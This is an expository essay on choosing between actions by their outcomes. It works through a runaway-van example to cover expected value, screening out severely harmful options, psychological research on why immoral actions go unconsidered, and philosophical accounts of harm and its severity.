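# Ranking actions by their outcomes and ruling out those with severe consequences

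## The parts of the decision: actions, outcomes and a ranking

Choosing between actions by their outcomes is a central topic in moral philosophy and decision theory. Moral philosophers mostly ask which actions are right and why. Decision theorists ask how an agent's choice should follow from what the agent believes and cares about, especially when the agent doesn't know what will happen. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Both fields address the practical problem of how an agent can use its moral values to choose one action from several when some would cause serious harm.

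### The van case

A van's brakes fail, but the driver can still steer. If she goes Straight, the van kills a pedestrian. If she turns Left, it wrecks an empty parked car worth $40,000. If she turns Right, it wrecks a stall worth $2,000 and, with probability *p*, kills a person hidden behind it.

Straight, Left and Right are the driver's *options*, the actions she could take. The *outcome* of an option is what would follow if she took it, described in every respect that matters morally, so "the van wrecks the stall" doesn't fully describe an outcome. Right has two possible outcomes, one in which someone dies and one in which no one does, and which one happens depends on something she can't control. Leonard Savage, who published the best-known theory of choice under uncertainty in 1954, called such things *states* of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015)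 explains that his distinction fits naturally into a table, with a row for each option and a column for each state.

| Option | Nobody behind the stall | Somebody behind the stall |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | Pedestrian dies | Pedestrian dies |
| Left | Loss of a $40,000 car | Loss of a $40,000 car |
| Right | Loss of a $2,000 stall | Loss of the stall; hidden person dies |

The *value* of an outcome is how good or bad it is. A *ranking* orders the options from better to worse, and may contain ties or gaps. *Screening* means removing options before comparing the rest. If the driver rules out Straight because it kills someone, and then asks whether Left is better than Right, she has screened and then ranked.

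Screening makes no difference here, because Straight would have come last on almost any values. It changes the choice only when it removes an option that would otherwise have been chosen, at least if an option that an agent may choose from a list is still one she may choose after other options are removed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists this assumption as contraction consistency. Removing Right could change the choice, because Right costs $38,000 less than Left, and if *p* is small the hidden person is probably not there.

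The decision has five steps. Options come to the driver's mind, and she predicts their outcomes, screens some options out, ranks the rest, and chooses one. Separating the steps is a convenience, since a real driver has perhaps a second and will run them together. A mistake at one step carries through to the next. If Left never occurs to her, for example, she can't choose it, however carefully she ranks the other options.

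### Rankings and scales

A ranking is *complete* if, for any two options, it either places one above the other or ranks them equally. It is *transitive* if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C.

Completeness is the easier of the two to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory asks whether anyone should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. If preference is defined as whatever a person would choose, as some economists define it, completeness follows automatically, since everyone ends up choosing something. Even if the driver freezes, she has chosen Straight. Most philosophers treat a preference as a judgment that explains the choice, and many of them think rationality doesn't require a judgment on every pair. A common compromise, which goes back to Richard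 Jeffrey, is that an agent may have gaps in her preferences as long as she could fill them without contradicting herself.

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a collector finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. If she starts with A, she will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then give up C and pay a dollar to get A back. She ends up with A again but a dollar poorer, even though every trade followed her preferences. Larry Temkin and others reply that different features can matter in different comparisons. A buyer might compare the first and second of three cars by speed, the second and third by safety, and the first and third by looks, and nothing guarantees that the resulting preferences are transitive. John Broome answers that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better", so the worth of a fully described option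 can't vary with the options it is compared with. The argument is relevant to the van example, where the driver is tempted to compare some options by dollars and others by deaths.

If a ranking of finitely many options is complete and transitive, we can always give the options numbers in the same order. These numbers form an *ordinal* scale, on which only the order has meaning. On Mohs's scale of mineral hardness, for example, talc has a 1 and topaz an 8 because topaz scratches talc, but the 8 doesn't mean that topaz is eight times as hard. The driver could likewise score a lost stall 3, a lost car 2 and a death 1, or score them 1,000, 999 and 1. Both sets of numbers carry the same ordinal information, although a death looks far worse than a lost car in the second set.

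On a *measured* scale (decision theorists say "interval" or "cardinal"), the sizes of the gaps also mean something, as they do with temperature. The standard way to measure the gaps uses lotteries and comes from Frank Ramsey (1926) and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944). Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. She can have either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two, and we adjust the odds until she doesn't mind which she gets. If the lottery then gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The end points are arbitrary, so Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could be scored 0, 3/4 and 1, or 1, 4 and 5.

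This method assumes what decision theorists call continuity, which implies that no outcome is so bad that an agent would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its probability. According to the Encyclopedia's entry, the many people who feel that no chance of dying is worth $10 would presumably still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though crossing carries a very small chance of death. But someone who sincerely believed that saving property could never justify any chance of a death would be rejecting continuity, and could not put deaths and dollars on a single scale of this kind.

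### Expected value and the doctor's three drugs

When an option has several possible outcomes, the orthodox way to score it is by its *expected value*: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. For an option A with possible outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on,

EV(A) = P(O₁) × V(O₁) + P(O₂) × V(O₂) + …

where P(O) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes A, and V(O) is its value. Decision theorists more often write "utility" and "expected utility", and the difference disappears when the numbers track how good the outcomes are. For Right the sum has two terms: *p* times the value of a death and a lost stall, plus (1 − *p*) times the value of a lost stall alone.

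The formula needs a measured scale, not just a ranking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows with an example about an umbrella. The chance of rain is 60%. If walking dry without an umbrella is worth 10, walking dry with one 5 and getting wet 0, then taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the values are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher score, because taking it scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. To work out an expected value, the driver would therefore need to know how much worse a death is than a wrecked car, as well as that it is worse.

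The philosopher Frank Jackson gave the best-known example of this kind of reasoning in 1991, adapting a case that Donald Regan had published in 1980. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A is very likely to relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

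Jackson's story has no numbers in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral uncertainty supplies some: a full cure is worth 100, a partial cure 90 and death −100, B and C are equally likely to be the cure, and A's partial cure is certain. Then

EV(A) = 90

EV(B) = EV(C) = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0

and Jill should prescribe A. The verdict doesn't hang on the exact figures. Since B and C come out at zero, A wins as long as a partial cure is worth anything at all. Nor does it need A to be a sure thing: if A did nothing one time in ten, and doing nothing counted as zero, its score would drop only to 81.

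Jill should prescribe A even though she knows that one of the other two drugs would do better. The case shows that it can be wrong to choose the option most likely to turn out best. B and C each have an even chance of being the best drug and A has none, so that rule would favor B or C over A. The rule fails because it depends only on how likely each option is to be best, and not on how bad the outcome could be otherwise.

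Weighing and screening both lead to prescribing A in this case, so it doesn't help us choose between them. A doctor who did no calculations but refused to consider any drug with a one-in-two chance of killing her patient would rule out B and C and prescribe A.

### Best in fact and best on the evidence

Suppose nobody is behind the stall. Then Right is in fact the best option, because it causes $2,000 in damage and everyone lives. The driver can't see that nobody is there, so what is best on her evidence depends on *p*. Philosophers also distinguish what is best given her beliefs. If shoes are showing under the stall's awning and she has failed to register them, her beliefs don't reflect her evidence that someone is there.

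Objectivists hold that the right action is the one that would actually have the best consequences. Prospectivists hold that it is the best one given the agent's unavoidable ignorance, which usually means the one with the highest expected value. *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason, 2013) compares the two views using the example of a driver approaching a familiar junction in the middle of the night. Other cars are rare there, but at her speed a crash with one she failed to see would probably kill someone. If no car is in fact coming, speeding through would do no harm, but objectivists and prospectivists disagree about whether that makes it right.

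Mason, a prospectivist herself, thinks Jackson's case doesn't decisively support prospectivism. Fred Feldman considered a case with the same structure and concluded that the doctor ought to give the drug that would actually be best, so the example persuades only those who already share Jackson's intuition. Jackson also argues that a guide to action must be present to the agent's mind, and the doctor doesn't know which drug is the cure. Mason objects that what a reasonable person would do on the evidence isn't always a usable guide either, because some agents are less than reasonable. She defends prospectivism on different grounds, and holds that morality requires that "where possible, we build uncertainty into our ranking of options".

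Objectivists can answer the charge of harshness by separating wrongness from blame. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the teenager dies when the bus crashes in a freak accident. Some utilitarians say that Alice acted wrongly but deserves no blame. That keeps the theory consistent, but this sense of "wrong" could not have helped Alice decide whether to buy the ticket. It is also doubtful whether any option is "best in fact". Calling Right the best option in fact assumes that there is a fact about what would have followed from the options the driver didn't take, and Hajek, in *Consequentialism Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals*, regards that assumption as highly dubious.

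Many philosophers accept both senses and use each for its own purpose. Jill can sensibly say "I see now that B would have been right" when she is learning from a case afterwards. Someone who still has to choose must rely on the evidence, because Jill can't follow the advice "prescribe whichever drug is the cure".

### A standard of rightness and a method of deciding

Critics of act-utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most good, have long complained that nobody could apply it. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that they were confusing a *standard of rightness*, which is an account of what makes acts right, with a *method of deciding*, which is the procedure an agent uses to choose what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to golfers, who don't calculate forces before they swing even though the laws of physics govern the ball's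 flight. The classic utilitarians said much the same. Jeremy Bentham, for example, wrote that he did not expect anyone to work through his calculus before every moral judgment.

There are good reasons not to. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, lists four things a person may not know, which are all the inputs to the formula: what her options are, what might follow from them, how good or bad that would be, and how probable it is. Finding them out can take more time than it is worth, as when someone spends months researching two cheap bicycles and loses 45 minutes a day walking to work in the meantime. People also bias their estimates in their own favour. The most serious problem may be that they know this about one another. If everyone would steal, hit or lie whenever they had convinced themselves that it would have the best expected outcome, nobody could trust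 anybody, and people would spend much of their effort protecting themselves and their property.

So nearly all consequentialists, the philosophers who judge rightness by consequences, recommend a decision method that consists mostly of rules. Hooker's rules prohibit physically attacking people or their property, stealing, breaking promises and lying, but a rule to prevent disasters overrides the others. In the terms used above, this is screening with an exception clause. A person can always decide this way and still believe that consequences alone make actions right.

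One problem with this arrangement is that someone can follow the recommended method and still act wrongly by the act-consequentialist standard. In Hooker's example, a boss asks an employee whether he left work early the day before. The employee follows the rule against lying and says yes. This annoys the boss, sours their relationship and does no good. Some critics add that a standard people ignore when making real decisions has lost its force. The usual defence is that people still need the standard to choose between methods and improve them.

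The distinction matters when interpreting people's choices, because different reasons can lead to the same behaviour. A driver who refuses even to consider steering at a pedestrian may believe that the act is wrong whatever the consequences, or she may think that refusing is the safest habit for someone with one second to decide.

The central dispute is whether such a refusal rests on anything besides good policy. Some philosophers hold that severe harm to a person can disqualify an action, whatever good the action would do. Others hold that such harm counts very heavily against an action, but that a large enough benefit could still outweigh it.

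## Actions that are never considered

The driver in the van case has many more options than Straight, Left or Right. In the same second she could jump out, look for the manual in the glovebox, or aim at somebody on the pavement. She is unlikely to think of any of these, and if she did, she would have no time to reject them one by one. These actions are excluded before screening begins, because a person can only screen out an option she has thought of.

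Psychologists have found that people tend not to consider morally wrong actions, much as they don't consider useless ones. The evidence comes mostly from asking people what is possible.

### When wrong actions seem impossible

*Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017) reports a study in which participants were given scenarios and judged whether events in them were possible. In one scenario, Josh is on his way to the airport for a hunting safari when his car breaks down near a busy intersection. Phillips (2017) sorts the study's 144 events into ordinary (Josh hails a taxi), improbable (he fixes the car by banging on it), physically impossible (he teleports to the airport), immoral (he sneaks onto public transport) and irrational (he sells his car for a ride). Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the others had to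 wait at least that long before answering.

People with time to think mostly said that immoral actions such as sneaking onto a bus are possible. People in a hurry called such actions impossible much more often, even though people do many of them every day. The Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) gives the researchers' rough estimate that participants called a quarter of immoral actions impossible on reflection and as many as half under time pressure. Phillips's summary in TheScienceBreaker, *By default people treat immoral actions as impossible*, gives almost 40% under time pressure and describes such answers as rare on reflection. The figures may differ partly because the second set also covers irrational actions, for which the effect was weaker.

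The second of the three studies used other words, asking for example what Josh "could", "might" or "may" do. When people had to answer quickly, all these judgments moved closer to their judgments of what he *ought* to do. The third study asked whether circumstances had forced someone to act, which depends on what else the person could have done. Suppose a ship's captain throws cargo overboard in a storm to keep the ship afloat. He could have thrown passengers overboard, but most of us would leave that option out and say he had no choice. Phillips and Cushman found that these judgments were in line with people's quick answers about what is possible, even though careful thought would have led to different judgments.

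*Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility* (Acierno, Mischel and Phillips, 2022) reports a later experiment from the same laboratory that repeated the first result with more material. In it, 192 people judged 240 actions in 12 scenarios. In one scenario, Emily has baked a cake for her son's class and realises just before serving it that it contains nuts, to which one child is allergic. She could serve ice cream, zap the nuts out of the cake, or lie that it is nut-free. Time pressure again made people more likely to call immoral actions impossible (*t* = 5.87), and irrational ones too (*t* = 5.31). Both differences were more than five times their standard error, so chance is a poor explanation, but *t* doesn't measure the size of the effect.

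The hurried participants were probably not just guessing. Guessing would push the share of "impossible" answers towards a half, which is roughly what happened with the immoral actions. It would also explain why people in a hurry judged physically impossible events *more* possible. But guessing should have affected ordinary actions as well, and judgments of those hardly changed in the 2017 study. Acierno and her colleagues also point out that guessing weakens correlations, and theirs got stronger. They asked another 584 people whether the same actions were acceptable, should be allowed, should be done and so on. For immoral actions, the average correlation between these judgments was 0.23 when people took their time and 0.83 when they answered fast.

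It's harder to dismiss the worry that rushed participants may take "possible" to mean "allowed", just as a parent who tells a child "you can't hit your sister" means that hitting isn't allowed. *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality* (2025) provides some evidence against this. In its experiments, children gave similar answers about what could happen, what has happened and whether a statement might be true. But the items compared were improbable things, like owning a pet peacock, so the results may not extend to wrong actions.

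Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, repeated the experiment as a registered report, a format in which reviewers approve the plan before the researchers know the results. They found the same effect, which varied with how bad the action was, for example between killing a person and torturing a child. They also expected war to make a difference, since soldiers may kill enemy combatants but not civilians, but it did not change quick judgments in the way they had predicted. War does change considered judgments. In three studies with 263, 557 and 793 participants, Watkins and Laham (2019) found that people thought it more acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five in war than in peace, especially when the person sacrificed was foreign to the one making the decision.

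The quick judgments may come from habits formed in ordinary life, which a sentence saying that there is a war on doesn't undo. This is a guess, and one surprising result is weak evidence for it. Replication evidence is also limited. In FORRT's online atlas of replications, the entry on *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible* lists only the study by Watkins and Brandt.

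Young children do the same thing without time pressure. Acierno and her colleagues cite experiments in which three- to five-year-olds said that stealing was impossible and would take magic about as often as they said this of breaking the laws of physics. Children also tended to call impossible and improbable events wrong and deserving of punishment. Adults can evidently tell wrong actions from impossible ones, but they seem to need a moment to do it.

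### Why likely and valuable actions come to mind

In these experiments, the researchers named each action and asked people about it, so the results don't show that sneaking onto a bus would never have occurred to the participants. Testing that requires studies in which people come up with options themselves.

Adam Morris, Phillips and two colleagues ran nine such experiments, summarised on *Latest Works*, the publications page of Phillips's laboratory, PhilLab. They found that people choose in two stages. First, people recall a few options that have turned out well in the past, even if past success has nothing to do with the present problem. Then they work out how good each of those options would be in the present situation. Someone cooking for a guest with a nut allergy might first think of her three most popular dishes, notice that two contain nuts, and make the third. She would not consider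 a dull dish that would have suited the guest better, because it has never been a success.

*How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) draws on findings like these from across the cognitive sciences and concludes that people by default consider actions that are both likely to occur and generally valuable. On this account, the default helps people make decisions because nobody can examine every possible action, and someone who considers only things that usually happen and usually go well will find a decent option most of the time. People don't consider immoral actions by default for the same reason they don't consider silly ones, which is that such actions have rarely been worth doing.

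Cushman suggested to the Harvard Gazette that leaving wrong actions out has a further benefit, since once people admit that a wrong action is possible, it may start to tempt them. If people leave actions out only because they seldom work, a successful thief should soon start thinking of theft. But if the point is to avoid temptation, keeping theft out of mind matters most when it would work. The experiments on Josh and Emily don't show which explanation is right, because they didn't vary how much the wrong action would achieve.

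Other people seem to treat the options a person considers as evidence of her character. In an experiment PhilLab describes under the title *Inverse option generation*, participants inferred a person's values from the options that came to her mind, even when she didn't choose them. We would think differently of a driver if we learned she had considered aiming her car at the pavement, whatever she then did.

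### Trades that people refuse to make

People sometimes think of an option but refuse to compare it with any other. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca (1997) called the values behind such refusals *protected values*, meaning values that people won't trade for anything else, especially money. Someone might hold, for example, that genetically engineering more intelligent humans is wrong no matter how much good it does. Baron and Spranca thought that these values come from rules about actions, which would explain why people who hold them care less about quantity. Someone whose rule is to take no part in destroying a forest would refuse whatever the forest's size.

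Refusing to consider an action can lead to more deaths than taking it, as in a dilemma by Ilana Ritov and Baron (1999). A convoy of food trucks is heading for a refugee camp during a famine. Sending it to a second camp instead would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die as a result. Participants tended not to divert the convoy, a choice that would lead to 900 more deaths than diverting it. People may also have a general preference for doing nothing, so a protected value needn't be the whole explanation.

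Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied what happens when somebody does consider such a trade. In their 2000 experiments, participants judged a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars either on a transplant to save a boy called Johnny or on other things the hospital needed. The researchers called this a *taboo trade-off* because it sets a sacred value against an ordinary one. Participants thought worse of the administrator if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved Johnny. But when he had to choose between saving Johnny and saving a second child, they thought better of him for taking his time. So they objected to his weighing money against a child's life at all, rather than to slow decisions in general.

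That attitude can do harm, because a hospital's million dollars might also save lives, only less visibly. It's also less firm than it sounds. Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000) found that many people gave up a supposedly absolute value once they had to think of counterexamples. Daniel Bartels and Douglas Medin (2007) argued that how much people care about numbers in these cases depends on what they focus on. This evidence suggests that some people who seem to refuse unconditionally haven't yet thought of a hard case.

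*An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes MoralDM, a computer program meant to reproduce these patterns. It took dilemmas in simplified English and checked them against a stored list of sacred values. If a dilemma involved none of them, the program added up the good and bad consequences of each choice and picked the one with the higher total. If the dilemma did involve a sacred value, the program compared the totals more coarsely. A companion paper, *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making*, borrows the image of a coarse balance whose precision can vary.

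A number *k* between 0 and 1 sets the coarseness. Two totals A and B count as close if

|A − B| ≤ *k* × max(|A|, |B|)

so a higher *k* lets a bigger difference pass as no difference. A sacred value raises *k*. If the totals then count as close, MoralDM picks the choice that violates no sacred value, which is often to do nothing. If they are still far apart, it takes the higher total after all.

In the convoy case, diverting the trucks scores 1,000 − 100 = 900 and doing nothing scores −900. In the paper's account, the program raises *k* from 0 to 1, treats the two totals as close, and leaves the convoy alone, as people tended to do. But under the formula the program should send the food to the second camp, because the totals differ by 1,800 and the rule allows a difference of at most 900, even with *k* at its maximum of 1. No value of *k* from 0 to 1 can make a positive total close to a negative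 one. The general idea may be fine, and Dehghani and colleagues report that the program matched the results of two psychological studies, but their main worked example doesn't support it.

MoralDM models a reluctance weaker than absolute refusal, because a large enough difference in the totals overrides the sacred value. It is also always given both choices, so it models people who dislike a trade but not people who never think of it.

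### Unthinkable, silenced and excluded

Psychologists describe this narrowing, and some philosophers have defended it. Bernard Williams, John McDowell and Joseph Raz all held that a good or reasonable agent doesn't weigh everything, but they disagreed about what she leaves out. To compare their views, suppose that the parked car in the van case belongs to the driver, who hasn't insured it. Going Left would now cost her $40,000, and if she goes Straight and kills the pedestrian, she keeps her car.

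Williams, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), argued that a person may find some actions *unthinkable*, meaning that she would not entertain the idea of doing them. She may regard it as dishonourable even to treat them as alternatives. A driver like this who sees a man in the road steers away without ever considering whether to keep the wheel straight and save the car. If a friend later pointed out that she could have saved $40,000, she would be appalled, or would wonder what he was talking about.

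In a later essay Williams imagined a man who can rescue either his wife or another person in danger, but not both. If the man saves her because she's his wife *and* because morality permits it, he has had "one thought too many". Tetlock's participants seem to have felt much the same about the hospital administrator.

In *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978), McDowell argued that when a virtuous person sees clearly what a situation requires, the considerations in favor of doing anything else are *silenced*. On his account, the driver may know that going Straight would save her car, but she doesn't see this as a reason to do it, so she has nothing to weigh against the pedestrian's life. A driver who is tempted by the money but resists would also turn Left, but in McDowell's view she doesn't see the situation correctly.

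Silencing must depend on which options the driver is comparing. The $40,000 is silenced when she compares Straight with Left. But if she knows that nobody is behind the stall, she should prefer wrecking a $2,000 stall to wrecking a $40,000 car, so the money counts again. McDowell can accept this, since he never claimed that money stops mattering in general. But then the considerations that count can change from one comparison to the next, which is the feature that Temkin used against transitivity and Broome rejected.

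In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Raz argues that a reason for an action can still apply even when the agent should not act on it. In his example, a friend offers Ann an investment late in the evening, and she has to decide that night. She's too tired to trust her judgment, so she turns it down without working out whether it is a good one. Her tiredness is an *exclusionary reason*, a reason not to act on certain other reasons, rather than a flaw in the investment. Raz thought that orders, promises and rules often work the same way.

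Suppose the van belongs to a delivery company, which has told its drivers to ignore the cost of property whenever they lose control. Raz's driver can think about the fact that her car is worth $40,000 and admit that this counts in favour of going Straight. But she has accepted a rule that excludes acting on that kind of reason, whatever its weight, so a more expensive car wouldn't change anything.

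All three drivers turn Left, so we have to change the case to tell them apart. Suppose the pedestrian jumps clear at the last moment. For Williams's driver, going Straight no longer means killing someone, so she can consider it like any other option. For McDowell's driver, saving her car becomes a reason again. Raz's driver is still in a van she can't stop, so the rule still applies to her, and she may wreck her own car without saving anyone. The company could defend its rule by arguing that drivers in a panic are bad at judging whether the road is clear, and that preventing deaths is worth a few needlessly wrecked cars. That is a good argument for the rule as a policy, even for someone who judges everything by consequences. Recommending McDowell's kind of perception as a policy would be much odder, since a person can't decide to stop seeing something as a reason.

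None of these accounts guarantees that the agent leaves out the right things. Many people once found it unthinkable that women should vote. McDowell avoids this problem by speaking only of the virtuous person, but a bigot may also feel that some considerations don't count, and he can't tell by introspection that his case is different. Raz's account has an advantage here, because people can still see the reasons a rule excludes and can later ask whether the rule was worth having. Whether a moral bar on killing needs such a justification is a separate question, which belongs with the arguments for constraints.

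### When the only rescue is a wrong act

Is it sensible, then, to leave wrong actions out of consideration? In ordinary life it clearly is. Searching for options takes time, and most of the ones that people leave out are bad. Roughly, a further option is worth examining if

*q* × *G* > *c*

where *q* is the probability that it beats the best option found so far, *G* is how much better it would be in that case, and *c* is what it costs to examine it. For someone who is late for a flight, the chance that theft is the best answer is tiny, and a missed flight isn't a disaster. When a life is at stake *G* is enormous, which speaks for looking further. But *c* may be enormous too. If the driver spends her one second searching, she has gone Straight.

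The trouble comes from *q*, because if the psychologists are right, people don't estimate it afresh for each emergency. They rely on what has usually been worth doing, and emergencies are unusual. A passer-by might be able to save a child locked in a hot car only by smashing the window, or to reach a struggling swimmer only by taking a stranger's boat. Both rescues require an act that is normally a crime, as does Left in the original van case. Decent people don't normally wreck a stranger's car on purpose, and a driver may hit the pedestrian because she is so used to respecting property that Left doesn't occur to her.

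Time pressure could make this worse. Acierno and her colleagues found that people were more likely to judge improbable actions impermissible when they had to answer quickly, and this was the clearest effect of speed on moral judgments of any kind of action (t = 7.17). Emily is unlikely to solve her problem by finding a nut-free cake somewhere in the house, but there would be nothing wrong with doing so. People in a hurry may mistake an unfamiliar rescue for misconduct even when it breaks no rule.

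Nobody knows how often people die because of this. In the experiments on possibility, participants judged actions on a list and did not have to think of a rescue while someone was in danger. Watkins and Brandt's finding about degrees of wrongness is somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that people might still consider breaking a window when they would not consider killing a bystander. Participants also recognised most of the immoral actions as possible when they had more than a second and a half to reflect, so a person with even a few minutes can think of many of the actions she left out, for instance by asking what she would do if nobody minded about the rules.

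Williams would object that some questions are better not asked, and Cushman's point about temptation and Hooker's about trust support him. These objections are strong for killing and maiming but much weaker for damaging property. Someone who would consider breaking a window in an emergency is hardly more dangerous to live with, and the owner can usually be repaid, whereas repayment can't undo the harm to the child in the hot car. So it makes sense to consider damaging property in an emergency, even for people who would rather not review the case for violence.

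This is easiest to do in advance, when *c* is close to zero. A driving instructor who tells learners to hit a hedge or an empty parked car rather than a person puts Left on the learners' list years before any brakes fail.

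## Predicting outcomes and judging how severe they are

Once the driver has thought of Left and Right, she has to predict what each would lead to. Suppose she looks at the stall and thinks only of canvas and fruit. She compares a $2,000 loss with a $40,000 one and turns Right. If it occurs to her that the stallholder may be crouching behind the counter, she realizes that turning Right might kill someone, and she may well turn Left. The street and her values are the same in both versions, and only her description of the outcome differs.

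### What an outcome description has to include

A description is detailed enough for a decision when no further detail would change how the options compare. It can omit the colour of the stall's awning, but it needs to include the possibility that a person is behind the stall. A driver who forgets this possibility in effect sets *p* to zero when she scores Right. A death is so much worse than a lost stall that the omitted risk may matter more than the loss of the stall, even when *p* is small.

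Descriptions can also be uneven. A driver might imagine everything that could be behind the stall but assume that the parked car is empty, and so hold Right to a stricter test than Left without noticing. The car is empty by stipulation in the van case, but on a real street somebody could be asleep on the back seat.

The agent's values determine what else belongs in the description of an outcome. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral uncertainty, an outcome can include the act itself and the identity and motives of the person who does it. Someone who thinks that killing is worse than letting die can therefore count a death she causes and a death she fails to prevent as different outcomes. Almost any moral view can then be expressed as a ranking of outcomes, so we learn little from hearing that someone judges by outcomes until we know what she includes in them.

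### What harm is

The driver also needs to know which parts of an outcome are harms. Many philosophers start from the *counterfactual comparative account*, which Hanna (2015) defends in *Harm*. On this account, an event harms a person overall if she would have been better off without it. To find out, we imagine the possible world most like ours in which the event doesn't happen. The harm is as great as the difference between how well off she is there and how well off she actually is.

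The account has a problem when something else would have done the same damage. In a case by Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so the account seems to imply that the heart attack didn't harm him. The same problem arises in the van case if a runaway lorry is right behind the van and would kill the pedestrian a second later. Being hit by the van first then leaves him hardly worse off, so on this account going Straight doesn't harm him overall.

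Hanna accepts this kind of verdict but softens it by distinguishing *overall* harm from *pro tanto* harm, which is harm in some respect. Life-saving surgery is pro tanto harmful because the surgeon cuts the patient open, though the patient benefits overall. The heart attack is pro tanto harmful to Batman because it is one of a group of events that together deprived him of his future.

That may be a fair description of the heart attack, but it makes harmful options hard to screen out. A rule against causing severe overall harm would allow the driver to go Straight whenever there is a lorry behind her. A rule against causing severe pro tanto harm would forbid that, but it would also forbid a surgeon from amputating a leg to save a life.

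The counterfactual account's verdict is harder to accept in an example from Alastair Norcross. A man in a rage chokes a philosopher called Phil. The man has been taking anger management classes, and without them he would have dismembered Phil. On this account, the choking was good for Phil overall. Hanna responds by changing the comparison when people act freely. Since the man could have refrained, Hanna compares the choking with how Phil would have fared if the man hadn't tried to hurt him at all.

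Two formal definitions handle such cases by adding a default. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), an event harms someone only if it leaves her both worse off than she would otherwise have been and below a default level of well-being. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) instead compares an action with a default action. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, she normally hasn't harmed him, because not giving people golf clubs is the default. If she owed him the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, so keeping them does harm him. This matches most people's judgments, but only because somebody has already decided what Alice owes Bob, so we can't use the definition to find out what she owes him.

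In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Joel Feinberg holds that someone harms a person by invading (blocking or thwarting) one of her interests. She has an *interest* in something when she stands to gain or lose by how it turns out. *Welfare interests* are interests in things people need whatever their goals are, such as health and enough money. *Ulterior interests* are interests in the goals themselves, such as raising a family or building a dream house. Wanting something isn't enough to give a person an interest in it. A football fan who hasn't bet on the match may be miserable when his team loses, but on Feinberg's view the defeat hasn't harmed him.

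A badly raised child is a hard case for this account. Suppose an uncle raises a boy to be cold and dishonest, and the boy grows up rich and content. Feinberg holds that the uncle hasn't directly harmed him, because the boy never had a stake in being good. Many people would say the uncle did the boy a terrible injury. Feinberg replies that being good and being well off are different things, and that we should want children to be good even when it doesn't benefit them.

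The two accounts can be combined, because "setback" doesn't specify what to compare the person's condition with. Feinberg later added a counterfactual test of his own, as Perry explains in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003). Perry prefers to compare the person's condition with their earlier condition. He considers cases like *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), in which two fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire left the owner worse off than he would have been without it, but he was clearly worse off than before. Perry's test has difficulties too. In one of Feinberg's examples, a kidnapper stops a woman from entering a beauty contest in which she would have won a million dollars. Feinberg counts her as harmed, although she is no poorer than she was the day before.

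Bradley concluded that moral theory should stop using the notion of harm, whereas Feit (2023), in *Bad things*, defends and extends the counterfactual account. Much of this dispute doesn't matter for ranking. To rank Straight below Left, the driver only has to compare the two outcomes. She needs to know which of them counts as "harm" relative to some third situation only if she means to rule options out *because* they harm someone.

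### Grading severity

The severity of a harm depends on which interest it affects, how large the loss is, how long it lasts, whether anyone can reverse it, and how many people suffer it. A death with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening would be as severe as any other death, but its low probability makes it count for less against the option. Keeping severity and probability separate matters when screening for severe outcomes, because averaging them can make a small chance of killing somebody seem no worse than a bruise.

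| Event | Interest affected | Size and duration | Can anyone reverse it? | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruise | Health | Slight; days | It heals | One person |
| Lost limb | Health, and many goals | Large; lifelong | No, though a prosthesis restores some function | One person, and perhaps dependants |
| Death | Nearly every interest | The whole remaining life | No | One person, and those who loved them |
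| Dented car | Money, convenience | Slight; until the repair | Yes | The owner |
| Burnt uninsured home | Shelter, savings, plans | Large; often years | In part | The whole household |
| Wrecked hospital generator | Money; patients' lives if the mains fail | From slight to total | The generator, yes; a death, no | From nobody to a whole ward |

Some of these are easy to rank. A lost limb is worse than a bruise in every way that matters, and death is worse still for almost anyone. But the dimensions alone leave gaps in the ranking. The burnt home is clearly worse than a bruise, but whether it is worse than losing a finger depends on how much weight we give to permanence, the number of people affected, and the kind of interest.

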